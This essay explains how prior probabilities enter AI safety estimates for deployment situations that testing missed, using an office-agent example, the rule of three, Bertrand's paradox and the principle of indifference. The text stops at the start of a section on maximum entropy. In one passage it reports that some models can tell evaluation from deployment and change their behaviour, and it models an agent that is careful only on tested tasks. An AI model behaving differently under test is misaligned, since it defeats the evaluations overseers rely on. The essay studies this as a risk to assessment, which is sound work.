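# Justifying priors over unseen deployment situations in AI safety estimates

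## Where a safety estimate depends on a prior

A safety estimate for an AI system states how often the system will fail seriously in use, such as in one session in a million. Developers base most of the estimate on testing, but a deployed system acts in too many situations for any test programme to cover them all. A situation here means the full set of circumstances, including the user, the task, the tools, the data and the surroundings. For situations that testing missed, the estimate has to rest on a prior, which is a probability based on what the assessor already believed about the system. Philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about whether evidence can make one prior correct and another mistaken, and the disagreement now bears on decisions to release AI systems.

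### Priors and Bayes' theorem

More exactly, a prior is a probability, or a whole distribution over an unknown quantity, that someone holds before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. Bayes' theorem is the rule for updating it. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(H) is the prior. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence across all the hypotheses. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior.

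Take a program that may contain a certain bug. If the bug is there, one run in ten crashes; if not, no run does. A tester who knows the programmers' habits puts the chance of the bug at 30%, then watches 20 runs finish without a crash. With the bug present, 20 clean runs have a probability of 0.9^20, or about 0.12. Without the bug they are certain. The posterior is

0.12 × 0.3 / (0.12 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.05,

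so the tester should now put the chance of the bug at about 5%. A more suspicious colleague who started at 90% would end, on the same 20 runs, at about 52%.

The same rule is often easier to use with odds: posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio, where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Both testers multiply their odds by the same 0.12, so their posterior odds differ only because their prior odds did. Enough further clean runs would bring their probability estimates together.

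If the bug instead causes crashes only on a brand of laptop that neither tester owns, twenty clean runs are certain whether or not the bug exists. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the testers stay at 30% and 90% however many runs they watch. Most problems with AI safety estimates come from cases like this.

### Safety cases and the inductive step

A safety estimate is usually part of a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. Engineers in the nuclear, defence and automotive industries have relied on safety cases for six decades, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). The practice is much newer in AI, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the methods for the most advanced models as nascent, with little guidance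 yet on how the results of a risk analysis should be used in the argument.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. In one kind of argument, the inductive kind, the developer infers from good evaluation results that the system is safe overall. Lee and colleagues note that confidence in this inference depends on how representative and broad the test conditions were, and that induction cannot guarantee future behaviour. They also reviewed 112 studies and found that AI safety cases most often pair a conditional claim with empirical evidence, so the inductive step is common.

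What would make the step sound? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three requirements:

- The sample must be large enough to separate a real signal from noise.
- The test inputs must represent the inputs that the system will meet in deployment.
- Good behaviour on the test set must carry over to inputs outside it, so that a pass reflects a lasting property of the system and not familiarity with the test.

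A bigger test of the same design helps with sample size and does nothing for the other two.

### Two unknowns and one equation

An assessor who uses test results to estimate safety in deployment faces two unknowns. The first is the situation distribution, which safety engineers call the operational profile: how often each kind of situation will arise. The second is how the system will behave in the kinds that testing missed. An assessor can know one without knowing the other. A company with years of logs from an older product may know its traffic very well but not know how a new agent will handle the rare parts of it. Another company may understand exactly how its agent treats image attachments without knowing whether users will send any.

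The gap between tested and real inputs can be wide. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries that real users had typed into chatbots. In textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and under 0.06 against the real queries. Kaur notes that the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not measure how far the benchmarks are from the real attacks they aim to imitate.

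Both unknowns fit into one line of arithmetic. Let u be the unseen share, the fraction of deployment sessions that will be of a kind not met in testing. Let q_s be the failure probability, meaning the chance of a serious failure in one session, for the kinds of situation seen in testing, and q_u the failure probability for the unseen kinds. Every session is of a seen kind or an unseen kind, so

failure rate = (1 − u)·q_s + u·q_u.

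This equation is undisputed and not specific to AI, but its terms depend on what counts as a "kind". If the definition includes the exact wording of the request, almost every deployment session is unseen and u is close to 1. If "handles an email" is a kind, u is close to 0, but q_s then averages over circumstances so different that a clean record in some of them is weak evidence about the rest. An assessor can move uncertainty from one term to another by changing the definition, but cannot remove it.

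### What 200,000 clean sessions establish

In a hypothetical case, an AI office agent reads a company's email, edits its documents, books meetings and makes purchases. Its developer has run 200,000 test sessions without a serious failure, such as a payment to the wrong account or a confidential file sent outside the company. Customers will run 20 million sessions in the coming year.

For the seen kinds the developer can use a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. Suppose each session fails independently with probability q. The probability of n clean sessions in a row is (1 − q)^n. Now find the value of q at which a clean run would have been a 5% fluke:

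(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small q, ln(1 − q) is about −q, so q ≈ 3/n. With n = 200,000, the bound is 1.5 in 100,000. Doctors use the same shortcut. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever a colleague reports a complication rate of zero.

"95% confidence" has two easily confused meanings here, which Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) compare in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of self-driving cars. In the classical sense, it means that if q_s were above 1.5 in 100,000, a run this long without failures would have had at most a 5% chance. In the Bayesian sense, it means that q_s has a 95% probability of lying below the bound, which requires a prior over q_s. The Bayesian claim therefore depends on a prior even for the tested part,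 but the prior has limited effect there because there are 200,000 observations. A uniform prior over all failure rates gives almost exactly the same bound of 1.5 in 100,000.

The bound still depends on two conditions. The test sessions must mix the seen kinds in roughly the same proportions as customers will, or the developer has bounded the wrong average. The sessions must also be close to independent. Kaur points out that test writers tend to produce many variants from one template, which then pass or fail together. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1 among them, a standard correction cuts the effective sample to 29% of its nominal size. The office agent's 200,000 sessions would count as roughly 59,000, and the bound would rise to about 5 in 100,000. Kaur treats the correction as only a rough guide, though there is no doubt that it raises the bound.

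If we grant the developer the better figure anyway, the seen kinds will produce at most about 300 serious failures over 20 million sessions. We assume for now that the unseen share u is 0.002, though statisticians can estimate it from how many kinds appeared only once in testing. Then 40,000 of the 20 million sessions will be of an unseen kind, and the damage from them depends on q_u.

| If q_u is | the unseen part adds to the failure rate | serious failures in a year from unseen kinds |
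|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 40 |
| 0.0075 | 15 in 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 |

At q_u = 0.001, unseen situations add little to the total. At 0.0075, they add as much as the upper bound on everything else. At 0.5, they supply more than 98% of the total, although they make up one session in 500. The values of q_u in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 500, and by definition no test session has covered these situations. An assessor who chooses between the rows is therefore choosing a prior, even if nobody records it as one.

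### Why more of the same tests barely help

If the developer runs another 200,000 sessions of the same kinds, again without a failure, the bound on q_s halves. But if q_u is 0.5, the upper figure for the total falls only from about 1,015 failures per million sessions to about 1,007.

Bayes' theorem implies that test sessions cannot change an assessor's relative confidence in two hypotheses that differ only on untested kinds of situation. Suppose both hypotheses give the agent the same tiny failure probability on tested kinds, but q_u, its failure probability on untested kinds, is 0.001 under the first and 0.5 under the second. Any record of test sessions is equally probable under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An assessor who starts at nine to one in favour of the first hypothesis will still be at nine to one after 200,000 clean sessions, or after 200 million.

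Kaur states that a clean record on one distribution of inputs puts no upper limit on the harm rate under another distribution unless some assumption links the two. All the harm could come from inputs that almost never appear in tests but appear constantly in deployment. Kaur also gives a parallel example from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike, a failed attack gives no evidence about whether the model is safe.

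An obvious objection is that good behaviour in 200,000 sessions must count for something elsewhere. Someone who is careful with invoices is probably careful with contracts. The objection is fair, and a slightly richer example shows how far it reaches. Let an assessor consider three hypotheses about the office agent:

- It is careful everywhere (almost no failures on tested kinds, q_u = 0.001). Prior probability 60%.
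- It is careful only on the kinds of task in the test set (the same q_s, but q_u = 0.5). Prior probability 10%.
- It is careless everywhere (q_s = 0.001, q_u = 0.5). Prior probability 30%.

Before any testing, the expected value of q_u is about 0.20. Clean sessions then count heavily against general carelessness, whose probability falls to about 0.3% after 5,000 sessions and is effectively zero after 200,000. The expected value of q_u drops to about 0.07. The tests therefore lowered the estimate for situations they never covered, because they ruled out a hypothesis that applied to both tested and untested situations. Nearly all of that reduction came in the first few thousand sessions. The ratio of "careful everywhere" to "careful only on the test set" is still six to one, as it was before testing. At an expected q_u of 0.07, the unseen kinds would still produce about 2,900 serious failures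 in the year, nearly ten times the bound for the seen kinds. An assessor who initially gave "careful only on the test set" a probability of 1% instead of 10% would get a much smaller number from the same data.

The middle hypothesis is plausible for current AI systems. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for an international review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. If an agent behaves differently when it detects a test, every deployment session differs from the test sessions in a relevant way, and the justified value of u could be far above 0.002.

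Tests of new kinds, by contrast, reduce u directly because they move situations from the unseen group to the seen one. A developer might collect sessions from pilot customers, for example, or build tests around tools the agent has never used. Some share of situations will still be unseen at release, and the estimate needs a q_u for that share.

### Ultra-high reliability

Safety engineers encountered the limits of testing well before anyone worried about AI agents. By the early 1990s, software was taking over flight controls and reactor protection, and required failure rates had become extremely low. Civil aviation required fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. This target was reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying, as Littlewood and Strigini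 (1993) noted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They asked whether anyone could demonstrate that a given piece of software met the target.

They gave the tester every advantage. They assumed no failures at all, and they set aside any doubt about whether the tests represented real use. They treated the software as failing at a constant but unknown rate and put a prior over that rate. With a prior meant to express complete ignorance, the probability of surviving a further t hours after t₀ clean hours comes out as

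t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When the future operating time t equals the time t₀ already run without failure, the formula gives a one-half probability of no failure during t. For even odds of a billion further hours without failure, the tester therefore needs to have already observed a billion hours without failure, which is more than 100,000 years.

Assuming ignorance is unrealistic for engineers who know how a product was built, so Littlewood and Strigini also worked backwards. They asked what a tester would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after a thousand hours without failure, that a product had even odds of surviving a million. In two of their solutions, the tester had to be almost that confident before testing began. The prior probability of surviving a million hours was 0.458 in one and 0.499 in the other, and the test raised it to 0.5.

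In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion without using priors. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, uses classical statistics to calculate how long a tester should expect to wait for a single failure. A failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission implies a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. That means 1.14 million years of testing on one copy of the system, or 114 years on 10,000 copies running in parallel. They also considered whether they could shorten the wait by extrapolating from how a program improves as engineers remove its bugs. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that failure probability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

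The aviation software standard that Littlewood and Strigini quoted set no numerical requirements for software errors, on the ground that no available method could support them, and prescribed good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice provides far less assurance than the target requires. British nuclear guidance limited the reliability that anyone could claim for safety-critical software to one failure in 10,000 demands, so designers who needed higher reliability had to add separate protection.

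Only part of this carries over to the office agent, whose developer is not asking for one failure in a billion and can easily run many test sessions. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but wrote that confidence is then limited by other doubts, such as whether the test equipment and the procedure for judging outputs are trustworthy. They also wrote that, contrary to a common reading of their earlier paper, there is no fixed numerical ceiling for all software, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available for it. For an AI agent, the assumption most likely to fail is that tests represent use, which they had granted for the sake of argument in 1993. Both cases depend on a prior, the aviation one because engineers lacked enough hours on the situations they could test,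 and the office agent's because none of the developer's many sessions cover the situations that matter most.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted strong priors that had a scientific foundation, but they doubted that many did, because software engineering had produced a long series of confident claims for particular development methods with little evidence behind them. Zhao and colleagues add a difficulty for assessors who have some real knowledge. An assessor may be able to defend a partial statement, such as an 80% chance that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. But Bayes' theorem requires a complete distribution, and the assessor usually fills it in with a convenient curve, which adds assumptions that nobody has argued for. Zhao and colleagues warn that when testing has produced no failures, the conclusion can be highly sensitive to those assumptions. Their own method therefore keeps the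 partial statement and takes the worst case compatible with it.

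## Equal probabilities and symmetry

The office agent's developer has no tests for estimating q_u, the failure probability on unseen kinds of situation. An assessor might start with the oldest rule for setting a prior, which is to list the possibilities and give each the same probability. The rule seems neutral and usable without expertise, which helps when a developer and a regulator have to agree on one number.

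### The principle of indifference

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace defined a probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases. He called cases equally possible if we are "equally uncertain of" their existence, in the translation quoted in *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2008). The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the rule its current name, the principle of indifference, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). In his version, alternatives are equally probable relative to our knowledge if we know no reason to assert one rather than another.

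The principle seems obvious for dice, but with dice we have more than a lack of reasons to favour one face. Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that we make sure dice are perfect cubes and that players roll them vigorously. This is evidence that the six faces are alike in every respect that affects the roll. Norton therefore separates two principles. One gives outcomes equal weight when every fact that favours one of them has a counterpart favouring each of the others. The other gives them equal weight when we have no grounds for choosing between them. He thinks physical symmetry is the more reliable guide for dice and darts.

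Even where we know little, we can apply the principle of indifference only after judging that the differences we do know about are irrelevant. Keynes gives the example of someone drawing a ball from an urn of black and white balls. We normally assume that a ball's colour doesn't affect whether they draw it. But if the black balls are iron, the white ones are tin and the person draws with a magnet, colour matters a great deal. Keynes could find no mechanical rule for judging relevance.

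A developer who uses a random number generator to pick one of 1,000 session logs for review can give each log a probability of 1/1,000, because engineers can inspect and test the generator. No comparable mechanism picks the value of q_u. The agent's behaviour in unseen situations comes from its particular training data and design choices, and nobody has evidence that these make every failure probability equally likely, so an assessor who spreads probability evenly over q_u can justify doing so only by ignorance.

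Defenders of the principle can reply that it has often worked. *Indifference*, by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, describes how the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon asked how often a needle dropped on a ruled floor will cross a line. If the lines are two needle lengths apart, and the needle's angle and its distance from the nearest line are independent and evenly distributed, the answer is 1/π, or about 0.32. Experimental results agree very closely with this answer. *The Well-Posed Problem*, by the physicist Edwin Jaynes (1973), cites a more important success. James Clerk Maxwell calculated the viscosity and other properties of gases by treating certain arrangements of molecules as equally possible, and experiments confirmed his predictions, including one that had seemed to contradict common sense.

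### How the description changes the answer

Norton adapts an example from Keynes in which a man comes from Great Britain, Ireland or France, and we know nothing about the size of these countries. If we assign each country equal probability, the probability that he comes from France is 1/3. If we merge Great Britain and Ireland into the British Isles and again assign equal probabilities, it is 1/2.

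The same thing happens with the office agent. If the assessor's form lists two possible outcomes for an unseen session, serious failure and no serious failure, each gets a probability of 1/2. If the form instead lists a payment to the wrong account, a leaked file, a deleted archive and no serious failure, the probability of a serious failure rises to 3/4, even though the agent is the same.

One might hope to avoid this by working with continuous quantities, which have no list to subdivide. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that they have the same difficulty. He asked for the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that fits inside it. There are at least three ways to apply the principle:

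- **Equal probability for each endpoint.** Fix one end of the chord and turn the triangle so that a corner lies there. The chord is longer than a side if its other end falls on the opposite third of the circumference, so the answer is 1/3.
- **Equal probability for each distance from the centre.** Fix the chord's direction. Its midpoint then lies somewhere along a radius, and the chord is long enough if the midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. The answer is 1/2.
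- **Equal probability for each midpoint.** The midpoint can be anywhere inside the circle. The chord is long enough if the midpoint falls within an inner circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The answer is 1/4.

Van Fraassen has a simpler example. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. What is the probability that a cube has an edge of less than 1 cm? If all edge lengths are equally likely, it is 1/2. But the same cubes have faces of up to 4 cm² and volumes of up to 8 cm³, and a cube with an edge of less than 1 cm has a face of less than 1 cm² and a volume of less than 1 cm³. The probability is therefore 1/4 if all face areas are equally likely, and 1/8 if all volumes are.

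An assessor of the office agent faces a similar choice. Spreading probability evenly over q_u from 0 to 1 gives a 0.1% chance that q_u is below 0.001. But engineers often think about failure rates in powers of ten. Spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of q_u, from one in a million to 1, gives each factor of ten the same probability. Three of the six factors of ten lie below 0.001, so the chance that q_u is below 0.001 becomes 50%.

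A customer that expects 1,000 sessions of unseen kinds in a year might instead want to know the chance of at least one serious failure among them, which is 1 − (1 − q_u)^1000 if sessions fail independently. This chance is 0.63 when q_u = 0.001, so a uniform prior over that chance gives a 63% probability that q_u is below 0.001. The last column below applies each prior to the 40,000 unseen sessions that the office agent will run in the year.

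| Quantity with evenly spread probability | Chance that q_u is below 0.001 | Expected serious failures |
|---|---|---|
| q_u, from 0 to 1 | 0.1% | 20,000 |
| Logarithm of q_u, from one in a million to 1 | 50% | about 2,900 |
| Chance of at least one failure in 100 unseen sessions | 9.5% | about 400 |
| Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 unseen sessions | 63% | about 40 |

An engineer could reasonably report any of these quantities, yet the expected number of failures varies by a factor of 500. The most optimistic and most pessimistic values of q_u differed by the same factor before the assessor applied the principle.

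### Restricting the principle to indivisible alternatives

Keynes knew about most of these contradictions and tried to repair the principle. He thought they arise when we treat two alternatives as equally probable even though one of them can be split into smaller alternatives of the same kind. He therefore allowed the principle only for indivisible alternatives. An alternative is divisible if our knowledge lets us split it into two possible, mutually exclusive alternatives of the same form as the original.

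This restriction handles the example of the man of unknown nationality. "He lives in the British Isles" splits into "he lives in Great Britain" and "he lives in Ireland", so an assessor may not give it the same probability as "he lives in France". If we define "country" so that no country contains two others, the principle applies again. Under the restriction, an assessor also may not give a statement and its denial 1/2 each merely because there are two alternatives. For example, "the agent fails seriously" and "the agent does not fail seriously" each cover many ways a session could go.

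For a continuous quantity the restriction is much less useful, because every interval contains smaller intervals. Keynes suggested dividing a line into equal segments of some definite length, however small, and treating the segments as the alternatives. Frank Ramsey (1922), reviewing the book, quoted this passage and judged that Keynes had not succeeded in stating when the principle is valid. Segments of equal length in q_u have unequal lengths on a logarithmic scale, so the assessor has to choose a scale before applying Keynes's suggestion.

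Keynes discussed a substance whose specific volume (volume per unit of mass) lies between 1 and 3, with density as its reciprocal. Spreading probability evenly over specific volume contradicts spreading it evenly over density, and Keynes conceded that there are no definite units here for defining equal ranges. He also considered a proposal to count the smallest intervals that anyone can physically distinguish, but replied that this might only introduce another conventional scale. An assessor who sorts failure rates into bands of a factor of ten, as many risk tables do, has also adopted a convention.

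### Jaynes's transformation groups

Jaynes agreed that indifference between events is dangerous, since we have to choose the events by intuition. He proposed indifference between problems instead. If two problems put us in the same state of knowledge, we must assign the same probabilities in both. The details a problem omits can therefore help determine its answer. For example, Bertrand did not specify the size or position of his circle, so if his question has a definite answer, that answer cannot depend on either. The changes that turn a problem into an equivalent one form a transformation group.

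Jaynes imagined someone tossing long straws onto a circle of radius R on the floor. Each straw that hits the circle marks a chord, whose midpoint is a distance r from the centre. Three kinds of change leave the problem the same.

**Rotation.** The observer may face in any direction, so the probability of a midpoint's position can depend only on its distance r from the centre. Let G(r) be the probability that the midpoint lies within r of the centre.

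**Scale.** Draw a smaller circle of radius aR around the same centre. A straw that crosses the small circle also crosses the large one, and its chord has the same midpoint in both. Among the straws that hit the small circle, the fraction with a midpoint within ar is therefore G(ar)/G(aR). Someone who looks only at the small circle faces the original problem at a different size, so this fraction must equal G(r):

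G(ar) = G(aR) × G(r).

The solutions are G(r) = (r/R)^k, where k is any positive number. A chord is longer than the triangle's side when r is less than R/2, which has probability (1/2)^k. The answer 1/2 corresponds to k = 1 and the answer 1/4 to k = 2. Evenly spread endpoints, which give the answer 1/3, are not a solution because their G(r) does not have this form.

If we translate the circle sideways by a small distance b, a straw whose midpoint was at distance r from the old centre, in direction θ, has its midpoint at distance |r − b cos θ| from the new one. The probability density of r is proportional to r^(k−1). Observers of the two circles must give the same set of straws the same probability, so r^(k−1) must equal |r − b cos θ|^(k−1) for all positions. This is only possible if k = 1, which makes the answer 1/2.

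Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested the result by standing over a five-inch circle and tossing broom straws onto it. The lengths of 128 chords closely matched the prediction. Jaynes explained that they matched because any other distribution of straws would give different results for circles in slightly different places, and a person who can barely hit the circle lacks the skill to produce such differences. He accepted that a precise machine could produce any distribution of chords.

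The same method gives a prior for a positive quantity whose unit of measurement is arbitrary, such as a duration t. Changing from minutes to seconds multiplies every value by c = 60. The densities in the two units must assign the same probability to the same events, so c × p′(ct) = p(t). If people using minutes and people using seconds are in the same state of knowledge, p′ and p are the same function, and so

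c × p(ct) = p(t) for every positive c.

Setting t = 1 gives p(c) = p(1)/c. The density is therefore proportional to 1/t, and every factor of ten gets the same probability.

A log-uniform prior removes the contradiction from the cube factory if we exclude sizes near zero. Van Fraassen considers cubes with edges between 1 and 3 cm. The probability of an edge below 2 cm is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. The probability of a face area below 4 cm² is log 4 / log 9, which is the same number.

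### Whether the symmetries are really there

Jaynes's result for scales does not justify the logarithmic prior on q_u, because a failure probability has no arbitrary unit. Tripling a failure probability of 0.5, for example, gives 1.5, which is not a probability. The density 1/x also has an infinite total between 0 and 1, so the assessor must choose a lower limit, and the results depend on that choice. The chance that q_u is below 0.001 is 25% with a limit of one in 10,000, 50% with one in a million, and 67% with one in a billion. A logarithmic prior may still be sensible if the failure rates of similar systems vary over many orders of magnitude, but the justification would then be evidence from those systems.

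Norton doubts that the argument establishes a perfect symmetry even for durations. People who measure in minutes know that their number will be one sixtieth of the number that people who measure in seconds get, so the two groups do not have exactly the same knowledge. Jaynes has to assume that this difference is unimportant. Norton finds that assumption plausible, but weaker than the exact symmetry we get by swapping two labels.

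A mixture of wine and water poses a more serious problem. The question is how probable it is that at least half of a 10 cc mixture is water, given that it contains at least 1 cc of each liquid. Van Fraassen reports a calculation by the philosopher Peter Milne that applies the logarithmic prior in two ways. The prior gives 0.27 when applied to water's share of the total, which runs from 0.1 to 0.9, but 0.5 when applied to the ratio of wine to water, which runs from 1/9 to 9. Jaynes had already admitted that he could not see how to apply his method unambiguously to such mixtures, and suggested that the problem might be so underspecified that no distribution could satisfy all the resulting symmetries.

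Nicholas Shackel argued in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007) that the symmetry requirement does not resolve the chord paradox, which therefore still counts against the principle of indifference. He objects that Jaynes solves a more restricted problem than the one Bertrand set. Bertrand did not mention the circle's position, but Jaynes needs a further assumption to conclude from this that the chords must follow the same distribution wherever the circle lies.

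*Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) shows that each of Bertrand's three answers follows from Jaynes's method, because the mathematical form of the symmetries depends on how we imagine the chords being produced. If a person throws straws at the floor, the circle can move while the straws stay where they are. If a machine instead picks two points on the circumference and joins them, the points move with the circle when we shift or enlarge it, and an even distribution of endpoints passes every symmetry test. Jaynes's method then gives 1/3, rather than the 1/2 it gives for straws.

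One can find out whether the symmetry holds for a real process. Jaynes could predict how his straws would land because he knew roughly how unskilled people throw. In van Fraassen's view, every such success depends on nature happening to fit the model, which nobody can know by reasoning alone. To justify a symmetry for q_u, an assessor therefore needs to know something about how training produces failures in unseen situations, which is the knowledge that was missing.

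### Can a probability represent ignorance?

Roger White defended the principle of indifference in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010) by arguing that its critics blame the wrong premise. His argument applies to the cubes. Suppose our evidence equally supports an edge below 1 cm and an edge between 1 and 2 cm, and also equally supports face areas of 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 cm². An edge below 1 cm means an area below 1 cm², and an edge between 1 and 2 cm means an area between 1 and 4 cm². Our evidence would then support an area of 1 to 4 cm² no more than an area of 1 to 2 cm², although the wider range includes the narrower one and two others with equal support.

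White finds this absurd, and the argument does not use probability at any step. At least one of the claims of equal support must therefore be false, and we can keep the rule that equal support calls for equal credence (degree of belief expressed as a probability). This is a good defence of the principle as a general truth, but it is little help in setting q_u, because the assessor must still find out by other means whether the evidence is symmetrical over q_u, over its logarithm or over neither.

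Norton accepts the conclusion White rejects, that a completely ignorant person should believe a broad claim no more than one of its parts. He thinks the mistake is to represent this state by probabilities. His argument begins with exact symmetries only. Suppose all we know about x is that it lies between 0 and 1. We can describe it equally well by x′ = 1 − x, and applying the same formula to x′ returns x. Norton holds that, because each description relates to the other in exactly the same way, ignorance about x and ignorance about x′ must take the same form.

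Many other formulas have this property. One is x′ = 1 − √(2x − x²), which also returns x when we apply it twice. Consider the probability that x is below 0.2. Under the formula 1 − x, values of x′ below 0.2 correspond to values of x above 0.8, so symmetry requires

P(x < 0.2) = P(x > 0.8).

Under the formula with the square root, they correspond to values of x above 0.4, so

P(x < 0.2) = P(x > 0.4).

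The probability that x lies between 0.4 and 0.8 must therefore be zero. We can show the same for an interval around any value between 0 and 1 by starting from numbers other than 0.2. But the total probability must be 1, so no probability distribution respects both symmetries.

An assessor could refuse to take the square-root scale seriously because nobody would report an agent's failure probability that way. Norton replies to this kind of objection that a reason for preferring one description is itself knowledge, so if we have one, we are not completely ignorant. The paradox returns if we know of no such reason. His result therefore allows priors that express partial knowledge, and he welcomes describing priors as products of a formal rule, such as maximum entropy or Jeffreys' rule, instead of calling them ignorance priors.

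On Norton's account, someone who is completely ignorant gives the same degree of belief to every claim that could be either true or false, and to its denial. If these degrees of belief were probabilities, they would all have to be 1/2, and the probabilities of three mutually exclusive outcomes would add up to 3/2, which is impossible. Norton instead uses a non-numerical degree of belief, which does not have to add up. This may well be an honest description of what an assessor knows about q_u, but the assessor cannot multiply it by 40,000 sessions to get an expected number of failures, or update it with Bayes' theorem.

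### Indifference and learning from tests

An assessor might tolerate a poor prior if later tests would correct it. Whether the tests can do so depends on which possibilities are given equal probabilities. Suppose the agent will face three sessions, each of which it passes or fails. There are eight possible patterns of passes and failures. If each pattern has a probability of 1/8 and the agent passes the first two sessions, only two patterns remain: pass, pass, pass and pass, pass, fail. They are equally probable, so the chance of a third pass is still 1/2.

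After any number of passes, the next session is a pass in half of the patterns that fit the record and a failure in the other half. The assessor would therefore still put the chance of another pass at 1/2 after 200,000 passes.

Now give equal probability to each possible number of failures: none, one, two or three. Each number gets 1/4. Only one pattern has no failures, so three passes have a probability of 1/4. Three patterns have exactly one failure, so each of those gets 1/12. After two passes, the chance of a third is

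(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4.

This is a case of Laplace's rule of succession. After s passes in n sessions, the chance that the next session is a pass is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For a long series, the rule follows from a uniform prior over the pass rate p. If all n sessions were passes, Bayes' theorem gives the chance of another pass as the integral of p^(n+1) divided by the integral of p^n, both from 0 to 1, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 200,000 passes and no failures, the chance that the next session fails is 1 in 200,002, or about five in a million.

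Keynes discussed the same choice for an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions, and he credited the logician George Boole with noticing it first. Keynes's corrected principle gives equal probability to each pattern of colours, not to each proportion. With four balls, there are six ways for half of them to be black but only four ways for a quarter to be black. Keynes concluded that our knowledge of the two proportions is not symmetrical, so giving them equal probability is a mistake. Even his corrected principle therefore supports the prior from which nobody can learn. Later in the book, he turned to separate principles of analogy and induction.

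Giving every pattern equal probability implies very confident predictions, though it may sound extremely modest. An assessor who held this prior for the agent's 20 million sessions would be about 97% sure that the number of failures would fall within 5,000 of ten million. We would use the same prior if we knew that a fair coin decided every session. The question of what to count also arises for arguments that count the goals an AI system might acquire in training.

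Laplace's rule permits learning, but it doesn't resolve the main difficulty about q_u. Before using the formula, the assessor has to decide whether the old cases are evidence about the new ones. If the assessor puts tested and unseen kinds into one series, the 200,000 passes count for both. The failure probability in an unseen session is then about five in a million, and the expected number of failures in 40,000 unseen sessions is 0.2. If the unseen kinds form their own series, both s and n are zero and the rule gives 1/2, or 20,000 expected failures.

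In *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), David Wolpert proved a more general result about learning algorithms, which take examples with known answers and predict the answers for new inputs. He considered only inputs that were not among the examples, and averaged each algorithm's errors over all possible ways of assigning answers to them, weighted equally. He found that every algorithm has the same average error. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems.

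For example, an agent with a clean record may face three untested kinds of situation. One assessor predicts that it will pass in all three, and another predicts that it will fail in all three. If the eight possible patterns of passes and failures are equally likely, each assessor gets an average of 1.5 predictions right, because every pattern has an opposite in which the two assessors' scores are swapped.

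A clean test record can sometimes support a prediction about new cases. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) argues that many learning algorithms use both data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses chosen by the user. Learning theory can then guarantee that, with enough data, the algorithm will predict nearly as well as the best hypothesis in that set. This guarantee is relative to the model and doesn't require any one algorithm to be best across all conceivable worlds.

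The three earlier hypotheses about the office agent formed a model of this type, and clean tests could lower the estimate of q_u because one hypothesis linked tested kinds to untested ones. An assessor who gave equal probability to every pattern would have excluded that link. But the usual guarantees of learning theory also require new cases to come from the same distribution as the examples, and sessions of unseen kinds by definition do not. The assessor therefore needs a reason to believe the link holds, such as knowledge of how the agent was trained or a record of how similar agents behaved on new tasks.

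## Priors set by a formal rule

The principle of indifference could not settle a prior for q_u, because the result depended on how the assessor described the possibilities. Several physicists and statisticians tried to replace it with rules that compute a prior from something people can agree on, such as a known average or the formula for the probability of the data. Two assessors who apply the same rule to the same problem get the same prior. Kass and Wasserman (1996) reviewed these rules in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* and observed that most Bayesian analyses rely on such priors, even though most Bayesians accept the subjective account of probability.

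### Maximum entropy

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, argued that decision theory would lack a satisfactory foundation until someone removed the arbitrariness from priors. He offered maximum entropy as one step towards that. The entropy of a set of probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ).

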